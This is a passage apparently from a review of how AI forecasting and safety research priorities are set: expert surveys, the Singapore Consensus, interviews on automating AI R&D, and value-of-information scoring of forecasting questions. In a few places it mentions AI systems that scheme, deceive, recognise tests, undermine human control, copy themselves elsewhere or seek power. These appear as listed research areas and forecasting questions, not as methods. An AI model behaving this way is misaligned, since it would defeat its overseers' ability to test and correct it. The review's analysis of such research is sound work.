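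Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, a 10,000-fold error in the estimated amount needed moves the forecast date by about six years. If it only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by about thirteen years. A researcher who varied only the brain estimate would miss how much its effect depends on the growth rate.

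The next priority is to run frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would record which forecasters were accurate and give their forecasts more weight on longer-term questions. If one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent, a simple average is 40 per cent. Giving the first forecaster three times the weight because of a better record would raise the combined forecast to 50 per cent. Nobody yet knows how to set such weights for questions about events decades away, so Sarma and colleagues list this as a research problem. They also want standard wording for questions, and research into which short-term milestones best predict later ones. Tournaments would also help to compare types of forecaster, since both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests in one earlier experiment.

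The third priority is robust measurement of capabilities, because forecasts of test scores are useful only if the tests keep working. MMLU, a widely used test of expert knowledge, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90 per cent. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and the best models soon became hard to tell apart. GPT-4 also filled in missing answer options correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the test during training. Sarma and colleagues therefore want permanent organisations that keep producing new tests, rather than one better test. They think RAND itself is one of the organisations that need steady funding. That is a conflict of interest, although the case for independent testing doesn't depend on who does it.

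They expect any fixed test to stop being useful eventually, so they want a mix of tests that stay useful for different lengths of time. One example is FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to stay difficult for AI much longer than ordinary test problems. But FrontierMath was not fully independent. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results.

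The fourth priority is to model how AI spreads through the economy. This requires data on how many companies use AI tools, how often, and for which tasks, as well as separate models for different industries. It also requires careful measurement of productivity, because users' own estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, so the 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to their current effect. Sarma and colleagues also want more economists in a field that computer scientists dominate.

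Finally, Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability, especially from AI systems doing AI research. Companies could record how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much of the code they write, how often they fail, and what kinds of research problems people give them. Only the companies have most of this information, and they may not want competitors or regulators to see it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start collecting it now in a standard format, even if they keep it private, so that they could share it later under an agreement. Meanwhile, researchers would work out how to report useful totals without revealing trade secrets.

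These figures can be misleading. AI might write 80 per cent of a company's code while research advances no faster, because each new advance is harder to find or because there aren't enough computers to run the experiments. Sarma and colleagues therefore want to track the overall pace of progress as well. They suggest that planners reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against thresholds that automatically trigger a policy, because people dispute what a threshold means when it is crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

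### Why the five cannot all matter at once

Sarma and colleagues warn that their priorities can't all be important at the same time, because they depend on contradictory beliefs about AI. On the shortest timelines, most of them won't matter. They present the whole agenda anyway, because they consider building unnecessary forecasting infrastructure a much smaller mistake than neglecting infrastructure that turns out to be needed. That is a reasonable argument for funding forecasting in general, but it doesn't help decide how to divide the money among the five priorities.

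Their warning does suggest a way to divide it. If AGI is two years away, monitoring inside AI companies could give useful information within months. A 24-month tournament would finish just as AGI arrived, and a well-tested model of how AI spreads through the economy would probably come too late. If AGI is twenty years away, organisers could run ten such tournaments and learn a lot about which forecasters to trust. A funder who thinks both dates are plausible should start monitoring first, because it is the most urgent if AGI is near, and begin the tournaments soon, because a track record takes years to build. Outside review of existing models is also relatively quick, and it could help the funder judge which date is more likely.

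### What changed in six years

Sarma and colleagues do not cite the 2020 study, but the two agendas have a lot in common. Both put validation first, though the 2020 question was mainly about checking forecasts against past data and near-term results, while the 2026 proposal is mainly about testing the assumptions inside the models. Testing assumptions has become more important because detailed models now influence expectations about AI, and no forecast of AGI has yet come due.

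Both groups also want better metrics and forecasts that help people make decisions. They agree about which forecasts deserve the most trust. The 2020 panel gave extrapolation 4.40 for feasibility and long-term forecasting 2.13. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power a robust signal of where AI is heading, and predictions of specific dates a weak one. To monitor rapid progress, they propose using many statistical models to process frequent data and having human analysts adjust the results. The panel scored hybrid methods of this kind highest.

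The two teams drew on much of the same literature, including Philip Tetlock's forecasting research and surveys led by Katja Grace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked from separate information.

The clearest addition is monitoring AI's part in AI research. None of the 38 questions rated in 2020 mentions it. The nearest item was a method, "immersive observation of AI labs", which scored 3.84 for importance but only 3.03 for feasibility, presumably because outsiders would struggle to get access. Having companies collect their own data avoids the access problem but makes the results harder to trust, since a company may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what its systems can do.

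The field later pursued several topics that the panel had rated low. The effect of language processing on AI capabilities ranked 32nd of the 38 questions for importance, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues found interesting given the recent progress in language processing. Most AI forecasts are now about language models. A broader discipline for measuring AI tied for last, yet Sarma and colleagues recommend research that breaks down AI capabilities as psychologists break down human intelligence.

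The other question in last place was whether researchers could identify a "minimum viable timeline", such as the date by which there is a 10 per cent chance of very powerful AI. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than preparing too early. A government can't follow this advice without a rough idea of the earliest plausible date. The panel may have given the question a low score partly because it seemed hard to answer, since it also scored only 2.50 for feasibility. Panellists also disagreed widely about its importance.

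The Delphi study and the 2026 agenda differ most on tournaments and prediction markets. The Delphi panel rated their importance at 2.99 and 3.18 respectively, although a third of first-round respondents had helped to build forecasting platforms. In the 2026 agenda, Sarma and colleagues reviewed such platforms as one of four main methods and made tournaments central to one of their five priorities. Wide use doesn't prove the panel wrong, since tournaments are fairly easy to run and produce numbers that people can quote.

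The two groups may also disagree less than their scores suggest. Prediction markets work poorly for distant events because bettors' money is tied up until the question is settled. At 5 per cent interest, a $100 bet that pays out after twenty years costs the bettor about $165 in lost interest. Very few people will make such bets, so a rich participant can easily manipulate the price. The panel rated tournaments and markets without being told the time horizon of the questions, so its low scores may partly reflect doubts about forecasting distant events, whereas the tournaments that Sarma and colleagues propose stop at 24 months.

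## Expert ratings of technical safety research

Five years after the Delphi panel rated questions about forecasting, a larger group of experts rated technical safety research in a similar way, and the area they ranked first was also about forecasting. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divided technical safety research into 105 areas and asked researchers how important and tractable each one was. They knew of no earlier study that ranked the field this way. They left out governance and policy to keep the survey to one kind of work.

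### How the ratings worked

The list of areas began with a 2024 overview of safety problems in language models by Usman Anwar and colleagues. About 15 experts suggested changes, and the final list had 20 categories. The IAPS team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers the team had picked as examples of work in each area. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the categories they knew best and rated the areas within them, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

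Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

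O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a promise score, which can be at most 25.

The two statements don't quite match, because the first assumes that the whole problem has been solved, while the second requires only measurable progress. If a problem would take $1 billion to solve, $10 million might pay for several good papers and hardly change the risk, yet the area could still score 5 on both. The scores also measure how strongly respondents agree rather than the size of the effect, so an area that would prevent a hundred times as many deaths as another gets the same 5 if respondents strongly agree in both cases.

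The survey had no question about neglectedness. The tractability statement partly covers it, but only if respondents knew roughly how much money each field already received.

### The areas that came first

The table shows the ten highest promise scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which capabilities emerge as models get larger | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
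| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking and cyber defence | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
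| Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security where many agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Researchers in the top area try to predict which abilities AI models will gain next. This matters because some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, have appeared unexpectedly as developers made models larger. O'Brien and colleagues cite one approach, in which researchers from Stanford and Toronto used small models' test scores to anticipate new behaviour in larger ones. A developer that knew in advance that its next model could help an amateur make a weapon would have time to prepare safeguards.

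Predictions of this kind are also easier to check than most forecasts about AI. Researchers can compare a prediction about the next model with the model's results as soon as it is trained and tested. Validation, which the Delphi panel put first, is therefore fairly simple here if a good test of the ability exists. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, six of the top ten areas are about improving such tests. But one respondent worried that research on emerging capabilities could also help developers produce dangerous ones, which might cancel out the safety benefit.

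Theoretical work scored much lower. Research on how training algorithms search for good solutions received the lowest promise score, 4.67. Respondents doubted that this work would prevent severe harm or that $10 million would advance it much.

### Important but hard to move

Nine areas had an importance score of at least 4 but a much lower score for tractability. Most of them concern security.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise |
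|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Encrypting and storing model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Running models in isolated, tamper-proof environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
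| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones safely | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Controlling access to model weights ties for third on importance alone, but ranks 44th when importance is multiplied by tractability. That ranking is reasonable for a foundation with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, coordinated programmes of two to five years for this kind of security work. However, a government with $1 billion can't use the tractability scores to choose among these programmes, because nobody asked respondents what $1 billion would achieve.

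The two-year limit has a similar effect on long-term research. Respondents who are confident that a theory of safe AI would succeed after ten years, but expect nothing measurable after two, should disagree with the tractability statement, however good they think the project is. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted results that funders could use soon.

### How much the order depends on a few people

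Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its promise score 19.83, which would have put it third, behind the weapons and deception tests. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. An importance rating of 3 from that person would have lowered the promise score to 19.13, level with tests of hacking and cyber defence in fourth place.

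The ranking of the weapons tests is equally sensitive to a single rating. If one of the three raters had scored their tractability one point lower, the tests would have fallen from second place to fifth. The score for hidden capabilities is much more robust, since 16 people rated that area. A one-point drop in one person's importance rating would lower its promise score by only 0.27, compared with 1.42 for the top area. Its raters also agreed unusually closely.

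Changing how the scores are calculated affects the ranking less than changing a rater. Scoring answers from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5 before multiplying them would leave the top eleven areas in the same order. O'Brien and colleagues say their published list of the fifteen most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both ratings, but two of the fifteen have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule strictly would replace these two with research on how agents share information and on serving people with different values.

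A more serious problem is that different people rated different areas. Those who chose to rate weapons tests may have been more generous than those who chose to rate theory. Raters may also have been scoring their own work, which the IAPS team couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. Not everyone favoured their chosen subject, though. The ten people who rated a mathematical approach to the incentives of AI systems gave it an average of only 2.90 on both questions.

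Comparisons within a category are more trustworthy, because respondents who chose a category saw all of its areas. For example, "debate", in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, scored 14.35, while the use of AI feedback in training scored 8.68. Ten people rated each area, and they were probably mostly the same people, because both areas belong to the same category. That gap is better evidence of a real preference than the gap between first and fourth place in the full ranking.

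O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which they interpret as broad optimism. Since respondents picked the subjects they knew, the result may reflect little more than people's tendency to believe in their own fields.

Twelve people rated the importance of designing AI systems that can be proven safe. Their average rating of 3.92 hides the widest disagreement in the survey. For example, seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s would fit the published average and spread. A funder looking for low-risk choices should probably avoid such an area, while a funder willing to back a long shot might want to hear from the people who rated it highest.

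Of the 105 areas, 29 have no score because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of these, research on preventing AI from concentrating power, was probably the area closest to the political questions in Dafoe's agenda. Of the respondents who described their expertise, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science, and 7 per cent named public policy. The missing scores therefore reflect who answered and aren't evidence that the topics matter less.

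### Surveys about companies, governance and safety as a whole

O'Brien and colleagues say their results support an earlier finding that tests for dangerous capabilities are among the most promising directions for research. They are referring to a GovAI survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, rather than which research was most promising. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, 25 of whom worked at such companies. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities before release. An expert could agree with this and still consider more research on these tests a poor use of money, because they think the existing tests are good enough.

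Schuett and colleagues presented 50 practices, and a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of them. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the 50 practices averaged 1.39. Assessing risks before release and testing for dangerous capabilities both scored 1.9, while telling other companies before releasing a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4. Respondents could agree with every practice because they didn't have to choose between them. The differences in score would somewhat help a company that can afford only ten of the practices, but they don't measure how much each practice costs or how much risk it removes.

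Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the level of agreement. "Companies should commission outside audits" is easy to support before anyone has decided who the auditors are or what they may see. Unfamiliar wording may have lowered it. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard way for large firms to handle risk, and the team thinks it should have explained the term better.

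Company staff agreed with the practices more than academics did, with averages of 1.54 and 1.16. This may not mean that companies would welcome more oversight, because their staff agreed less with some individual practices. Company staff averaged 1.4 on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 on notifying a government before release, compared with 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 13 academics in the sample, only a very large difference would have been.

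In 2023, Rethink Priorities ran a separate survey on governance goals, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, for the funder Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. For example, getting governments to require safety tests would fit that definition, while drafting a bill for one country's parliament would be an intervention. According to Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page, the team sent the survey to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about the subject.

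The think tank provides a summary of the results only on request, so funders have no public ranking of governance goals to compare with the technical one. Even with both sets of results, the comparison would be difficult unless both groups had used the same definition of importance. A critic could also object that good intermediate goals should come from working backwards from the desired outcome, and that averaging opinions is a poor substitute.

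The largest surveys asked about safety research as a whole. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 70 per cent of those asked said that society should prioritise safety research more, compared with 49 per cent in 2016. This is useful evidence for increasing the total budget, although only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. It doesn't help with dividing the budget, because a researcher who wants better hacking tests and one who wants a mathematical theory of safe AI would both answer "more".

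### Interviews about automating AI research

Testing whether AI systems can do AI research was one of the 29 areas without a score in the IAPS survey, so a funder who relied only on the IAPS ranking wouldn't have seen the topic. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

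In 18 of the interview transcripts, the researcher argued that automated AI research would make other risks worse by speeding up progress in every capability. In 17, the researcher was concerned that laws, institutions and people's understanding would fall behind. If the first argument is right, the topic is hard to score as one area among 105, because its importance depends on the dangers it would accelerate.

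The figure of 20 out of 25 describes the study's participants, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" or through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. Others came from professional contacts and recommendations. People who study a possibility are more likely to take it seriously, though Field and colleagues also looked for sceptics. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

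Field and colleagues also found a divide between researchers at AI companies and those at universities. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating their own work, and said that seeing rapid progress first-hand had persuaded them. More of the academics expected major obstacles, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

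Because of this divide, a panel's result can depend on its make-up. Suppose 90 per cent of company researchers and 50 per cent of academics consider a topic urgent. In a panel of 40 company researchers and 10 academics, 82 per cent would consider it urgent. With the same opinions within each group, the figure would be 58 per cent in a panel of 10 company researchers and 40 academics.

Some of the counts also depend on how Field and colleagues classified the answers. In their abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research skills for internal or government use. In the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted the transcripts for the charts.

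The interviewees were divided on "red lines", or limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One concern was that a precise threshold, such as a test score, might have little to do with the danger it is meant to represent. Almost all favoured greater transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated. A practical first step would be for companies to start recording this information in a standard format, as Sarma and colleagues propose.

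### How joint statements set priorities

Experts can also agree on priorities at a meeting, without scoring them. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee of eight, including Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had prepared a draft. They based it on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back, and on 13 other sets of priorities from companies, public bodies and academics. Several rounds of comments and revision followed, as in 2026.

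The result covers three kinds of research: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. Like the IAPS team, the organisers excluded policy research, but they used a criterion that the rating surveys lacked, which they call mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information, because both would suffer if people stopped trusting aircraft. AI companies might similarly share ways to set risk thresholds. This criterion suits an international meeting, but it could favour research that is easy to share over research that would prevent more harm.

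The part on risk assessment includes forecasting, which covers trends in how people use AI, predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, and models of their effects on society. The drafters call assessing and forecasting these effects one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and give labour, misinformation and privacy as examples of effects to measure. But forecasting shares one of the seven headings in that part, and the text doesn't suggest how much money or effort each heading should receive.

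*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes somewhat closer to a ranking. It singles out three problems as critical because of what happened in the previous year:

- growing misuse of AI, especially for cyber attacks and sexual abuse material
- models that anyone can download, which are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones
- AI systems that can recognise tests or undermine human control

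The new edition also sorts research by policy area. For AI agents in the economy, it prioritizes reliability and security, which it treats as obstacles to wider use. That area's priorities do not include effects on jobs and wages, so an economist would still need to consult a separate agenda.

The participants meant the 2026 text to complement the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on evidence. The report's 2026 edition names several gaps in that evidence: new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, nobody understands the inner workings of models well, tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, and developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private. The gaps concerning new capabilities and testing closely match the top of the IAPS ranking, where predicting new capabilities came first and tests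 took most of the next places.

As with the lists of 2014 and 2015, though, the projects share people and sources. Bengio chairs the report and helped draft the Singapore text. Sören Mindermann worked on the report and coordinated the writing in Singapore. Anwar's overview supplied the starting list for the IAPS survey and was one of the 13 sets of priorities behind the 2025 Singapore draft, so a topic missing from it could easily have been missing from both the survey and the draft.

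### What agreement without ranking hides

A joint statement of research priorities can hide disagreement about how to divide funding. Suppose half of one group would spend the whole budget on cyber security and the other half would spend it all on understanding how models work, while everyone in a second group would divide the money equally. Both groups could sign a statement that lists the two areas as priorities, but a funder who responded by dividing the money equally would disappoint everyone in the first group.

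Researchers may disagree about verification (checking a system against its specification) in ways that the joint statements don't show. Both Singapore texts give verification its own section, which suggests that researchers broadly support it, but the most divisive area in the IAPS survey was designing systems that can be proven to meet their specifications. The two topics aren't the same, because verification also includes less ambitious methods.

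The joint statements include a kind of judgement that a ranking of research areas misses. On child safety and image-based abuse, the participants in 2026 described the science as comparatively mature and said the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In a survey like the IAPS one, an expert who agreed could give research on the problem a low tractability score, but could not say that the money should go to adoption instead.

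Organisers could keep the advantages of a meeting and still reveal disagreements by asking each participant to anonymously divide an imaginary $100 million among the listed topics before leaving. Letting participants allocate some of the money outside research would show how many thought it would be better spent there than on another study.

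## Ranking questions by the value of their answers

In rating surveys, experts directly rate how important a question is. A value-of-information estimate instead combines how likely each possible answer is with how much that answer would change a belief or a decision.

### How much an answer would change a belief

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The forecaster is watching for an indicator, an event that would change this estimate, and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. The estimate will rise to 30 per cent if the event happens and fall to 5 per cent if it doesn't. The two new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10). Otherwise the forecaster would already have a reason to hold a different estimate.

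One simple measure of the indicator's value is the expected squared change in the estimate, which here is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010. Squaring stops the rises and falls from cancelling out.

A more dramatic indicator might raise the estimate to 60 per cent but have only a 1 per cent chance of happening. If it didn't happen, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5 per cent. The expected squared change is then about 0.0025, a quarter of the first indicator's. People who list warning signs from memory tend to think of dramatic ones, so the calculation is a useful check.

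### When the answer would change a decision

A large change in belief is worth nothing to a funder who would make the same choice without it. Suppose the funder can pay for one of two projects. A safety project is worth 100 units if a catastrophe would otherwise happen and nothing if it wouldn't, while a public health project is worth 8 units either way. At a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the safety project is worth 10 units on average, so the funder chooses it.

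If the funder can wait to see whether the first indicator happens, the choice may change. If it happens, the safety project is worth 30 and the funder still chooses it. If it doesn't, the safety project is worth only 5, and the funder switches to public health. The average result is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4 units, so the answer is worth 2.4.

With the dramatic indicator, the safety project is worth either 60 or about 9.5. Both are more than 8, so the funder chooses the safety project either way, and the answer is worth nothing. If the public health project were worth only 4 units, the first indicator would be worth nothing too, even though it would change the funder's beliefs just as much. An answer is also worthless to this decision if it arrives after the funder has spent the money.

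Calculating how much a question's answer is worth to a decision requires a list of options and their payoffs, which few people can supply for AI policy. The main research on AI questions has instead measured how much answers would change people's beliefs.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such project from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The team found the experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, through its own contacts and its funder, Open Philanthropy. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 above 10 per cent, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000 people.

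Each interview lasted about an hour. The expert first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by about 2030, had at least a 10 per cent chance, and would raise that probability a lot. The expert chose the best event and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070, so that the events formed a path towards extinction. A map of such paths, with a probability for each branch, is called a conditional tree. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Even so, the interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

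Staff at the institute then turned the suggestions into 75 questions, most of them precise enough to check. One expert had described AI locking many people out of control over an important part of their lives, as if they were on a blacklist. In the finished question, this counts as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for three months. Staff sometimes adjusted these thresholds, because a forecaster learns little from an event that is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

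### The formula

McCaslin and colleagues measured the change in belief with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. If a forecaster moves from probability p to probability q, the divergence is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the improvement a forecaster who now believes q would expect from replacing the old forecast, under a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. If U is the ultimate outcome (extinction) and c is the indicator, the value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

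VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) means the probability of U if c happens. The team then divided by the largest value any question could have for that forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen:

maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = P(U)

Dividing a question's value by the maximum possible value gives a percentage. In the earlier example, the maximum at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is 0.325. The first indicator has a value of 0.044, or 14 per cent of the maximum, and the dramatic indicator has a value of 0.0076, or about 2 per cent. Without this division, someone who gives extinction a 0.1 per cent chance would give almost every question a tiny score, simply because they have so little uncertainty to remove.

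### The highest-scoring questions

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated a selection of the questions. All eight superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely, averaging 0.25 per cent, while the experts averaged 17 per cent. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum value for some of the questions. The last two questions come from forecasting websites.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
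|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
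| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, with alignment very difficult and too little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that appears to be aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI outscores at least two of three graduate students in an exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

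Superforecasters mostly looked for evidence of actual harm, while experts learned more from questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. On average, the absence of an aligned AGI by 2070 raised the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by a factor of 1.5 but lowered the superforecasters' to 0.8 times their original value, perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that there would probably be no AGI at all.

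The experts also found the later questions much more informative than those for 2030, with an average of 5.9 per cent compared with 0.63 per cent. Most of what would change these experts' minds may therefore happen too late to serve as an early warning.

Questions about work and wages would probably score close to zero in this study, because its only ultimate outcome was extinction. A labour ministry could use the same formula with a different ultimate outcome, such as unemployment above 15 per cent in 2035, and would get a different ranking.

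### One rater's effect on the ranking

The question about AI stopping people from voting or moving freely ranked first for 2030 in both groups. Among the superforecasters, it ranked first because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The formula converts these numbers to a score of 25 per cent, while the other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5 per cent.

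That score also depends on the formula. The same person's answers would score only about 5 per cent if measured by expected squared change, again as a share of the maximum. The Kullback–Leibler measure gives much more weight to a jump from a very small probability, which is reasonable for someone who cares whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. But it also makes the ranking very sensitive to how carefully people choose between numbers such as 0.1 and 0.3 per cent.

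After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. They present the scores mainly to demonstrate the method. The table is better evidence of the kinds of question each group preferred than of which question should come first, and even the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

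### Popular questions and informative ones

The institute also had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 rated questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular ones. For events up to 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. For later events they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

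One superforecaster's answer of 25 per cent to the question about voting and movement accounts for some of this lead. If that question's score had been the average for the other seven superforecasters, the interview questions for 2030 would still have been roughly six times as informative as the popular ones.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair. The team chose most of the 13 questions from its 75 partly because they had done well in an earlier round of quick ratings, but it chose the website questions for their popularity. Users of these sites pick questions they enjoy or consider important in themselves, and few are trying to learn about extinction. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00 per cent. The result is still useful to a funder who might otherwise treat popularity as a sign of importance.

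The subjects differed too. Questions about harm from AI made up 20 per cent of the interview set and 7 per cent of the website set, which had more about AI capabilities and investment. The institute says an earlier tournament had similarly shown that progress on existing AI tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's impact. It says Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took this into account when it asked researchers to propose better tests.

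### How stable the answers were

The same superforecasters had rated most of the questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each instead of 20. The two sets of scores should have been similar if they reflected settled opinions, but for the 2030 questions the correlation was almost zero (0.03). The person who later gave the voting question 25 per cent had first given it 1.8 per cent, although its wording hadn't changed. Some other questions had changed, and more thought should alter some answers, but these are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

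For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but this figure depends heavily on a few very high scores that stayed high. For questions that scored below 1 per cent, the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to get right. Someone might give extinction a 1 per cent chance, an indicator a 20 per cent chance, and extinction a 10 per cent chance if the indicator happens. But the last two figures alone imply at least a 2 per cent chance of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, so their survey prompted people to revise inconsistent answers, though consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

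The institute later asked the superforecasters to consider combinations of four of the best indicators. Seven took part, and their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in the main survey. Much of the rise came from one person, whose estimate went from 1 to 4.2 per cent. News about AI in the intervening months and the exercise itself may both have contributed. If thinking through the scenarios is enough to quadruple someone's estimate, a single survey is a weak basis for ranking questions.

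Using colleagues as stand-ins for experts didn't work well either. To save the experts' time, the institute had five people who knew the experts' views make the first selection. It then added a randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts rated it second among the 2030 questions. The stand-ins may therefore have removed good questions before any expert rated them.

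### What would bring two sides closer together

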